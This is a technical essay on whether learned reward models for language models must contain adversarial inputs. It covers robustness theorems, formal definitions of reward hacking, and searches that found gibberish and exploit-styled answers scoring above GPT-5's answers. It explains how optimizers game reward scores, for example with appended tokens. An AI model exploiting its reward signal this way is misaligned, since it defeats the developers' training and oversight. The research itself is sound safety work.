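A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^2,043 different texts of exactly 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. The simplest distance between two such texts is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ.

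In a part of their paper about corrupted training data, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a result called McDiarmid's inequality, and the same argument works for texts. Let f(x) be the smallest number of tokens someone must change to turn the text x into an error. Changing one token can change f by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such function of n independent coordinates. If a is the average of f, then

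$$\Pr[f \le a - b] \le e^{-2b^2/n}$$

and the same limit holds for the chance that f is at least a + b.

An error has f = 0, which is a below the average. If 1% of texts are errors, setting b = a gives 0.01 ≤ exp(−2a²/n), so a is at most √(n/2)·√(ln 100). For n = 400 that is 14.1 × 2.15, or about 30 changes for the average text. Going another 30 changes leaves out at most 1% of texts. So 99% of texts lie within

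$$\sqrt{n/2}\,\left(\sqrt{\ln 100} + \sqrt{\ln 100}\right) \approx 61$$

token changes of an error.

Accuracy again helps only a little. If just one text in a billion were an error, the distance would still be only about 95.

### Words depend on one another

Real tokens are not independent, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose 99% of texts are in English and 1% are in Finnish, and a reward model overrates every Finnish text but makes no other errors. Almost every token of an English text must change before the model overrates it, so the nearest error is close to 400 tokens away. This could not happen if tokens were independent, because nearly every text would then mix the two languages.

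Milder dependence between tokens weakens the guarantee without removing it. If a text consisted of 20 independent sentences, the inequality would apply to sentences instead of tokens. The same calculation with n = 20 shows that the attacker might have to rewrite about 14 of the 20 sentences.

Dependence doesn't prove that text is safe, either. Mahloujifar and colleagues include the random orderings of a list among their concentrated spaces, even though the positions in an ordering depend on one another because each item appears only once. Text might be concentrated too, but the researchers who measured concentration on real data used images.

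The inequality applies exactly to the random numbers a language model draws to choose its tokens, one per token, because the draws are independent even though the tokens aren't. If 1% of a model's 400-token texts are errors, then for 99% of its texts, changing at most 61 of the 400 draws would produce an error. But each token depends on the earlier ones, so changing a single draw can alter everything after it. The original and the error may have no sentence in common. For the same reason, Fawzi's theorem about smooth generators doesn't apply, since it needs a generator whose output changes little when its random numbers change little.

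The bound from Shafahi and colleagues for attackers who may change k of n values, 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), depends on U, the limit on how densely a class can cluster. The proof also works for strings of tokens if U is the probability of the likeliest text divided by the probability of picking a given string uniformly at random. If only a tenth of the vocabulary could sensibly come next at each point in a text, sensible texts make up 10^−400 of all 400-token strings, so U is at least 10^400. The bound is positive only when U is below about 10^173, even if the attacker may replace all 400 tokens, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

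That theorem would also address the wrong kind of error. It covers only classes to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. Let the two classes be texts that deserve a score above some cutoff and texts that don't. Random strings scored badly on the reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish, so for a fairly high cutoff the low-scoring region probably fills nearly the whole space. The theorem could then apply only to good texts, showing that small changes can push their scores below the cutoff, whereas the worry about reward models is that bad texts will score too high.

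### What the changed text deserves

A faintly altered copy of a photograph has the same correct label as the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no equivalent. Two different texts are never completely indistinguishable, and changing one word can change the meaning, as when "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet.

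They examined two well-known attacks that fool text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms. People rated how strongly they agreed that the new text kept the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. One attack changed a film review's "riveting" to "baffling" and its "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier then labeled the review negative, which was arguably correct.

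Morris and colleagues then tightened the rules of one attack so that its changes better preserved meaning and grammar. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of these classifiers' apparent failures therefore depended on edits that changed the text's meaning or made it ungrammatical.

Changing sixty-one tokens can replace two or three whole sentences, which can easily turn a good answer into a bad one. The error-region definition allows for this, so the theorem for independent tokens would still be true. But it would mean much less than it does for images, because the overrated text near a good answer could be a different answer.

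The problem is worse under the corrupted-instance definition, which Shafahi and Dohmatob use. Under that definition, an edit that ruins a good answer counts as a successful attack even when the reward model correctly lowers the score.

### Embeddings bring the distance back

The proofs might be applied to embeddings instead of words. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, so a text of 400 tokens becomes a point with about 1.6 million coordinates. Unlike the text itself, that point can be moved a small distance in any direction.

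Each position in the text can hold only 128,000 different embeddings, which are isolated points in the embedding space. Almost all the points between them correspond to no text, so a language model that produces text can't reach them. A reward model that also scores images is more vulnerable, because an attacker can adjust pixels in small steps.

Shafahi and colleagues considered data that fill no volume, for which U is infinite. They suggested adding a little random noise to every value to give the data some volume, then looking for adversarial examples near the noisy data. This makes sense for images because a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph, but adding noise to a text's embedding produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any text.

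The bound is also too weak to be useful for text. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the noise covers a tenth of that range, the noisy texts fill only about 10^−1,636,000 of the cube, even if every string of tokens counts as a text. This makes U so large that the bound guarantees nothing for any change shorter than about 1,095, while two random points in the cube are typically about 523 apart.

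A small distance in embedding space also doesn't match a small edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains this for a standard certification method, which puts a box around every permitted input and checks the whole box. If an attacker may replace any one word with any other, the box has to allow every word at every position, so it contains every sentence of that length and the method can't certify anything. Researchers usually avoid this by permitting only replacements from a short list of synonyms.

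### Classifiers that provably withstand a few edits

For some tasks, researchers have built text classifiers with no adversarial inputs nearby. For example, the classifier in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with a probability of, say, 90%, classifies what is left, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose 99% of the copies of an email are classified as spam, and a spammer then replaces six of its words. Each replaced word has a 90% chance of being deleted from a given copy, so all six disappear with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%, leaving a copy that looks just like a copy of the original. At most the other 47% can be classified differently, so at least 52% are still classified as spam. The guarantee fails with seven replaced words. The classifier estimates these shares from samples, so each guarantee holds with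 95% confidence.

The guarantees use edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced words. This suits text better than Hamming distance, which can count one word inserted at the start as a change at nearly every position. The table gives results for five datasets, and its last column is the number of edits that the classifier provably withstands on the median test text.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, certified classifier | Median certified edits |
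|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news, LUN dataset | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news, SatNews dataset | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

On at least half of the spam test set, no six edits of any kind can change the classifier's answer. If "nearby" means a few changed words, the nearness claim is false for this classifier. This robustness lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

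*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, improved the method by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. This raised the average guarantee on the spam data to 12.35 edits, at 96.9% accuracy. The result is consistent with the calculation for independent tokens. For 228 independent words and a 3.1% error rate, McDiarmid's inequality puts the average distance to an error at no more than about 20 changes, and the guarantee is below that limit.

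The method did worst at predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, which is probably the closest of these tasks to reward modeling. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 56.2%, and the average guarantee covered less than one edit.

These certificates guarantee that the answer stays the same, which helps only if the correct answer also stays the same. A reward model with a guarantee against any single edit would have to give the same verdict on "it is safe to take this with alcohol" and "it is not safe to take this with alcohol". Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on film reviews because adding or removing a word such as "not" can matter there. They accept that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and in the later paper they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

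Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limited how much any one-character edit can change a network's scores. When classifying news by topic, their network was 74.8% accurate without an attack. They could verify 38.8% accuracy against any one-character edit and 13.9% against any two. The method doesn't yet cover transformers, but a limit on scores is the kind of guarantee a reward model would need. Even with that limit, a bad text could still get the highest score, because small increases add up. If each edit can raise a score by at most 0.1, then 400 edits can raise it by up to 40.

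### An optimizer can write anything

The limit on distance is a choice about what the attacker may do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study such rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where they apply. A spammer faces something like a limit on edits, because the message must still sell something.

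A language model being trained to maximize a reward score has no such limit. It starts from a prompt, has no original text to preserve, and can write any string up to a maximum length. Developers often penalize the model for drifting from its earlier behavior, but the penalty depends on how likely the earlier model was to write the text, not on how many words have changed.

Without the distance limit, the existence claim is about the highest scores that good and bad texts can get. Let r(x) be the model's score for a text x, G the set of texts that are good by the intended standard, and B the set of bad ones. A perfect optimizer can end up with a bad text if

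$$\max_{x \in B} r(x) \ge \max_{x \in G} r(x)$$

This condition contains no distance. It also contains no probabilities, so it doesn't matter how rarely anyone would write the bad text by accident.

Having adversarial inputs nearby is therefore not enough to make a reward model exploitable. For example, a reward model might have bad answers that should all score 2 but can score 6 with one extra word, while the best answers correctly score 10. Every bad answer is one edit away from an adversarial input, yet an optimizer that finds the highest score still produces a good answer. A weak optimizer might get stuck at 6, but a stronger one would get past it.

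An adversarial input also doesn't have to be close to an ordinary answer. A guarantee against six edits to ordinary answers would not have excluded the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's story. Even with independent tokens, the proofs also don't cover errors that are rare enough. Suppose all 400-token strings were equally likely and one in 10^297 were an error. McDiarmid's inequality could then guarantee that 99% of texts can be turned into errors only by allowing every token to be replaced. There would still be more than 10^1,700 errors, and an optimizer needs only one of them to have the top score.

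An error's closeness to the original text still matters when a reward model checks text that must also serve another purpose, such as instructions that must keep working after someone disguises them. Small edits can also help a search, which may reach a high score through many slight improvements. It then matters whether those improvements lead all the way to a bad text with a high score, and a theorem about the nearest error doesn't determine that.

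The table's second column gives the published assumption, and the last two columns are inferences about text. Even if text met every assumption, none of the theorems would show that a bad text gets a top score.

| Theorem from 2018 | What it assumes | Does text meet the assumption? | What would follow for a reward model if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | Inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and some errors | No. Texts are separate strings, and their embeddings are isolated points. | Most texts would lie close to a wrongly scored one. |
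| Fawzi and colleagues, smooth generator | A small change to the generator's random numbers makes a small change to its output | Not for a language model's usual way of writing, where one changed draw can alter all the later text | Most texts would lie close to one on the other side of a cutoff, perhaps correctly. |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Continuous values, and a class that isn't too dense | No. Tokens are discrete, and even noisy embeddings are far too dense. | Most good texts would lie close to a low-scoring point, which usually wouldn't be a text. |
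| Shafahi and colleagues, few changed values | A class that isn't too dense | No. Sensible texts are far too small a share of all strings. | Changing some of the tokens would push most good texts below a cutoff. |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, concentrated spaces | Concentrated inputs, such as independent coordinates, and some errors | Tokens are not independent. Text might still be concentrated in some other way. | With independent tokens and 1% errors, 99% of 400-token texts would lie within 61 changes of an overrated one. |
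| Dohmatob, transport condition | Distributions far apart in space also differ greatly in relative entropy, and the classifier makes some errors | Unknown, and the answer depends on the distance chosen | Most good texts would lie within a predictable distance of one that scores below a cutoff, perhaps correctly. |

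## 2022 to 2026: proofs about reward functions

Proofs about reward functions examine when maximizing a learned reward function gives a poor result according to the true one, which expresses the intended standard as a number. They address whether an optimizer ends up with a bad answer more directly than the distance to the nearest error, which doesn't determine that outcome. They also don't require a way to measure distance between inputs.

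### When raising one reward lowers the other

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a reward that an optimizer could exploit. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model, for example, is a policy for choosing tokens. The value of a policy, J, is the average total reward it earns. A learned and a true reward function are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

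$$J_{\text{learned}}(\pi) > J_{\text{learned}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π′ to π then looks like an improvement by the learned reward but makes things worse.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room. A learned reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two plans. A plan that cleans more of those two rooms gains at least one point there and loses at most one point for the kitchen, so its true reward is at least as high. A learned reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (one point) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (two points).

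Leaving something out can therefore be harmless when the robot has only eight plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that it stops being harmless once policies can mix their actions freely. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a collection in which any small enough change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the collection. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

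The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F_π(s,a) is how often policy π does so, with later steps counting for less. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. A policy's value is the sum of R(s,a)F_π(s,a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the visit counts, so policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the true reward's surface through a policy in the open set crosses the learned reward's surface at an angle, the two surfaces bound a wedge of points where the learned value is higher than at that policy and the true value is lower. The open set extends a little way in every direction from the policy, so it includes some of those points, and the pair of rewards is hackable.

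To avoid this, the two surfaces must coincide. Such surfaces are flat and parallel everywhere, so any two policies that tie under one reward then also tie under the other. If the rewards never rank a pair in opposite orders, they must also agree on every other comparison. The theorem still holds when restricted to policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

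### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

Skalse and colleagues found the opposite for finite sets of policies. They argued that for any true reward, some other reward is unhackable, doesn't value all the policies equally, and still ranks them differently from the true reward. They gradually changed the true reward into its negative, which reverses every comparison. The policies' values change continuously, so two policies must tie before any comparison reverses. At the first such tie, the reward gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks strictly, but it reverses no comparison.

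*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) pointed out that this argument also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies give answer A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and otherwise give answer B. Every reward that favors A ranks them in one order, every reward that favors B ranks them in reverse, and any other reward ties all three, so no reward can tie just two of them. The correction is minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition. Even when the condition is met, the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable reward exists, and training on human comparisons may not find it.

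### A hackable reward with the right answer on top

Hackability is much easier to satisfy than the existence claim, as an example with three outputs shows.

| Policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always give output A | 1 | 1 |
| Always give output B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Always give output C | 0 | 0 |
| Give A 55% of the time and C 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Always giving B beats the mix of A and C on the learned reward and loses to it on the true one, so this pair is hackable. Both rewards still rank the outputs in the same order, and an optimizer that maximizes either will choose A. The learned reward has no adversarial input, since its only error is to overrate a middling output by 0.1. The pair would be hackable even if the learned reward gave B 0.5001. On the set of all mixtures, the theorem in effect makes any learned reward hackable if it differs from the true one by more than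 a change of scale and an added constant.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If a bad output outscores every good one, then the policy of always giving the bad output and the policy of always giving a good one form a hackable pair. Hackability is necessary for a bad output to outscore every good one, but far from sufficient. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that knowing two rewards are hackable isn't enough to determine whether the policy that results from optimization is good or bad.

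Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies that the learned reward rates low and the true reward rates high, which an optimizer is unlikely to come across. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimized. The claim that they are almost certainly hackable is well supported, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't be safely optimized.

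The definition is more informative when applied to a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that applies the definition to two policies, the one that maximizes the learned reward and a reference policy. The rewards are then hackable only if one policy scores higher than the other on the learned reward but lower on the true reward, which is close to what developers want to know.

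*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead uses economics to argue that reward hacking is inevitable. Employees whose bosses measure only part of their work tend to shift effort toward that part, and the paper treats an AI system trained on a reward model as a case of the same problem. It argues that hacking is unavoidable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. This is a good reason to expect the system to neglect whatever the reward model doesn't measure. But an answer can neglect some quality and still be decent, so a missing dimension doesn't by itself give a terrible answer the highest score.

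### Worst-case error and average error

A simple bound shows what would rule out bad top scores. Suppose the learned score r̂ is never off by more than η on any output. Let x̂ be the output with the highest learned score and x* the one with the highest true score r. Then

$$r(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{r}(\hat{x}) - \eta \ge \hat{r}(x^*) - \eta \ge r(x^*) - 2\eta$$

The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest learned score. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the best output has a true score of 10 and η is 0.5, the optimizer's choice has a true score of at least 9, however powerful the search.

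Developers can't measure η for text, because they can't check every string. They can measure an average error on sample texts, but that average hardly limits the errors on rare texts, including the strange ones that an optimizer might find. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the error on an output with a probability of one in a million can be as large as 100, because 100² × 0.000001 = 0.01. For an output with a probability of one in 10^20, the error can be as large as a billion.

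Large errors aren't always harmful, though. Adding 1,000 to the score of every answer to a prompt makes every error large but leaves the ranking unchanged. Bradley–Terry training can't detect such a shift because it uses only differences between scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gap between learned and true rewards can be arbitrarily large even when this training has minimized its loss.

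Average error is more useful when developers penalize a language model for drifting from its earlier behavior. The usual penalty is the KL divergence (relative entropy) between the new model and the earlier one, multiplied by a strength λ. The best policy under this penalty gives an answer y the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\hat{r}(y)/\lambda}$$

where π_base is the earlier model. Take a bad answer that the earlier model writes once in a million times and that wrongly scores 100, while all other answers score 0. With λ = 10, the new model gives this answer about 2% of the time. With λ = 5, it does so 99.8% of the time.

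Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if both rewards are bounded, the loss from using the learned one is at most a constant, which depends on λ, times its root-mean-square error on the earlier model's answers. So a small average error can keep this loss small if the penalty is strong. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

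### What a training set can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) summarize their conference paper on which training data make it safe to maximize a learned reward. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution D safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. The error is a fraction of the true reward's range.

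They first prove a guarantee. If D gives every action in every state some probability, there is an ε small enough to make D safe. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R} \cdot \min D \cdot L$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and min D is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. They also show that no condition of this kind can be weaker by more than a factor of √2.

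For a single choice among answers to one prompt, the first two factors come to about 0.7. If there are 1,000 answers, all equally common in the data, and L is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.007% of the reward's range. That might be achievable. But there are about 10^2,043 texts of 400 tokens, so even if all of them were equally common in the data, the average error would have to be below about 10^−2,044 of the range.

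In the corresponding failure result, ε is fixed in advance, and D is unsafe if some bad policy uses only actions whose total probability in the data is below ε. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data might contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such answers make up 0.5% of the data and ε is 1%. A reward model could score these answers just above the best refusals, score everything else correctly, and still have an average error of about 0.5%. An optimizer would then choose the harmful answers.

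Collecting more examples of one style of harmful answer corrects the reward model only for that style. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe. With ε = 1%, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar failure for Bradley–Terry training with a KL penalty, provided every prompt has a bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write.

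These proofs show that some reward model would fit the data well and still fail. The premise that every reward model anyone could train would fail is a much stronger claim. Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box and don't estimate how likely it is to produce one of the bad models. They point out that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The proofs do establish that a low average error doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to maximize. Any assurance of safety has to come from something else, such as knowledge of how networks generalize.

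### Choosing well without scoring everything

A reward model may not need accurate scores to pick a good answer. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a system can learn to select a good answer from several candidates. They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the true reward belongs to a known class. They also assume that a reference policy writes a good answer to practically every prompt with at least some fixed probability. The training data contain several of the policy's answers to each prompt, each correctly labeled.

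Given d pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, there are 2^d ways to decide which answer in each pair is good and which is bad. If a class of rewards contains a matching reward for each of these ways, the verdicts on some pairs can't be used to infer the verdicts on the others. The alignment dimension of the class is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

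Hanneke and colleagues proved that selection is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that with enough examples and candidates, the selector's error rate falls below any chosen target with high probability. Their method learns to compare a good answer with a bad one, runs a tournament among the candidates, and returns the one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad answer is correct and there are B bad answers, each good answer wins at least B times and each bad one at most B − 1 times. The method therefore returns a good answer whenever the candidates include one. If a fifth of the reference policy's answers are good, 27 candidates will include a good one 99.8% of the time.

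In one example, choosing a good answer is easier than scoring each answer. Each prompt has 11 numbered answers, and those up to an unknown cutoff are good. The cutoff varies randomly from one prompt to the next, so no amount of data makes it predictable for a new prompt. A learned reward that only labels answers good or bad therefore often fails when one candidate is just below the cutoff and another is just above it. Choosing the lowest-numbered candidate always works if any candidate is good.

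Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a numerical reward and then maximizing it could work in general, but it can work in this example. If each answer's score is the negative of its number, no bad answer ranks above a good one, even though the score contains no information about where the cutoff lies. A learned score can therefore measure quality poorly and still rank a good answer first.

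For open-ended text, a finite dimension may be of little practical use, because by their lower bound the number of examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the dimension. If the class contains every way of labelling 400-token answers to one prompt, its alignment dimension is half the number of such answers, or about 5 × 10^2,042. A useful guarantee requires a much smaller class that still contains the intended standard.

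The guarantee also allows a small rate of mistakes and covers only candidates that the reference policy generates. It therefore doesn't cover an optimizer that can submit any string, including gibberish that the reference policy would almost never produce. The theory also assumes that each answer is labelled good or bad, whereas in practice raters usually compare two answers.

### Learned models with no adversarial inputs

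Like the tic-tac-toe lookup table, a model has no adversarial inputs if it has memorized the correct score for every possible input, such as each of a help desk's 500 prewritten replies. A model can also be right about inputs it has never seen. Suppose the true rule is one of 1,000 known candidates, the training labels follow it exactly, and each of the other 999 rules disagrees with it on at least 1% of inputs. A wrong rule then fits one random example with a probability of at most 0.99, and 1,600 of them with a probability of at most about one in ten million. The chance that any of the 999 wrong rules fits all 1,600 is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000. If none does, only the true rule remains, and it is correct on every input, even if there are infinitely many.

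Even for free text, a model can avoid giving top scores to bad answers by rejecting almost everything. It could memorize 10,000 answers that careful raters approved and give every other string the lowest possible score. If the raters were right, this model has no adversarial inputs. But it can't identify good new answers, which is what reward models are mainly trained to do. Rejecting every unfamiliar answer is an extreme version of the wide margin that Christiano hoped a model could keep around anything disastrous.

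None of these cases helps much with a reward model that has to judge new text. Raters can label only a tiny share of possible answers, and nobody has a short list of candidate rules that is known to include human judgment. A large network can represent many functions that agree on ordinary prose and differ only on strange strings, and no number of random samples of prose can distinguish them. Raters also make mistakes, so a model that recovered their rule exactly would reproduce their errors.

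### Planning with a learned model of the world

A planner can also go wrong even when its reward function is perfect. KataGo is programmed with the rules of Go, so it can work out the position after any move. Other programs, such as MuZero, learn a world model that predicts what will happen after each action, and they use those predictions to plan. If the world model mispredicts an action's consequences, a plan can look excellent and turn out badly.

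*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends hackability to this case, calling a learned world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The new proof uses how the value changes when the policy changes slightly. If some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no change does this anywhere in an open set, the model must either rank all policies correctly or value them all equally. So a learned world model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless one of those two conditions holds.

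This has the same weakness as the theorem about rewards, since an exploitable world model may still put the right plan first. The paper therefore also defines a graded version, in which a reversal counts only if each of the two value differences is larger than ε. Let every step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the total variation distance (the most by which the predicted probability of any event can be wrong). No reversal larger than ε can occur if the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

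$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, H is about 10.6 steps. A simpler sufficient rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. By that rule, planning ten times as far ahead requires predictions a hundred times as accurate.

Like the 2η bound, this guarantee depends on the largest error over all states and actions. A world model that is accurate on typical data may still have a large δ because of a few situations that were rare in its training data, and optimization may favor actions that lead to them.

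## 2023 to 2026: what searches have found in text reward models

The proofs about reward functions don't show how often training produces a model that ranks a bad answer first, so researchers have searched for bad text that real reward models score highly. The searches differ mainly in which text they allow. Some allow only edits to existing answers, others allow any readable answer, and a few allow any string.

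### Rewording that keeps the meaning

The simplest tests use fixed edits and no search. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. It applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing both answers, adding typos or surrounding the text with quotation marks. It then tested whether ten leading reward models still scored the better answer higher.

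Models of every size lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a header. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, which showed that some models had relied on the format as a shortcut.

These results support a version of the nearness claim, since a harmless edit often reversed a correct ranking. But a worse answer can outscore a better one without scoring near the top. The edits were also the same for every model, and Wu and colleagues expect edits aimed at a particular model to do more damage.

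Models that grade the steps of a math solution seem to handle rewording better. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested two of these process reward models, which score solutions from 0 to 1. Paraphrasing a solution lowered its score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 on Qwen's model but only 0.15 on Skywork's. The Skywork model was therefore stable under rewording but not good at detecting bad reasoning.

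### Readable answers that score too high

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and an answer written to exploit a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs in the "hedge stripping" category. A model with 20 billion weights did worse in most categories than models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

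Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for new weaknesses in each model. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model, used in place of human judgment during the search, scored very low. Afterwards, people compared each answer with another answer to the same prompt. An attack counted as successful if the target gave the higher score to the answer that people thought was worse.

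The table shows how often people confirmed a success. For comparison, it includes ordinary training against the target, run for three times as long as was useful, and an attack that swaps words for synonyms.

| Target reward model | Weights | Synonym swaps | Overlong ordinary training | Search with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
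| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. People could see that these answers were bad, so the high scores were mostly imitation error, unlike high scores for answers that mislead the raters themselves.

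The attacks on the smallest model worked only weakly on the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. But the search was designed to find answers on which two models disagree, so these results don't show that a second reward model would catch most problems. When the researchers attacked the 340-billion-weight model, the second model was the 70-billion-weight one, so those attacks were bound to transfer badly to it.

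Bukharin and colleagues also trained two small reward models on the same data in different random orders, using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. For every test prompt, the search found an answer that one small model scored above average and the larger model placed in about the bottom 5%. The other small model tended to give these answers very low scores despite having the same training data, so a misleading cue in the data can't fully explain the errors. They look more like the errors specific to a single network that Nakkiran found in image classifiers.

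### Gibberish, and why random gibberish matters

Zhang and colleagues trained language models to search for high-scoring outputs, using only the target reward model's scores, and scrambled the language models' vocabulary so that the output was no longer language. They ran two versions of this search against each of two reward models. The one based on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The percentages are the share of outputs that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

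| Text | Llama-based model, average score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, average score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| First search | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Second search | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model gave random tokens very low scores, so developers who tested it on a few random strings would have had reason to think it rejects gibberish reliably. If random tokens had scored as high as the searches' output, that would have meant the models were bad at judging anything unlike ordinary text. Developers could have found that problem with the same test and might have fixed it by training on some random strings. Scrambling alone wasn't enough to produce high scores either. Before training, the second search's outputs averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and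 only about 1% of them beat GPT-5.

The scores also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues scored truncated versions of the first search's outputs. On the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, well below the scores of GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30, so testing only shorter pieces of the same gibberish would have missed the problem.

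Zhang and colleagues compared the gibberish with one GPT-5 answer per prompt and didn't look for the highest score a good answer could get. The scale has no ceiling, so some excellent answer might score higher than the gibberish. To match what the second search found on the Llama-based model, an answer would have to score about 26 points above GPT-5's average, which seems unlikely but isn't impossible.

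### Ordinary training is also a search

Developers who train a language model to maximize a reward score are searching for high-scoring text, even if they aren't looking for flaws in the reward model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as this training continues, the learned score keeps rising but the true quality of the answers eventually falls. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the study also found that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

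Tiwari and colleagues first searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition math problems. They optimized up to 100 tokens on eight solutions, then added the same tokens to eight solutions to new problems.

| Process reward model | Average score on new problems | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
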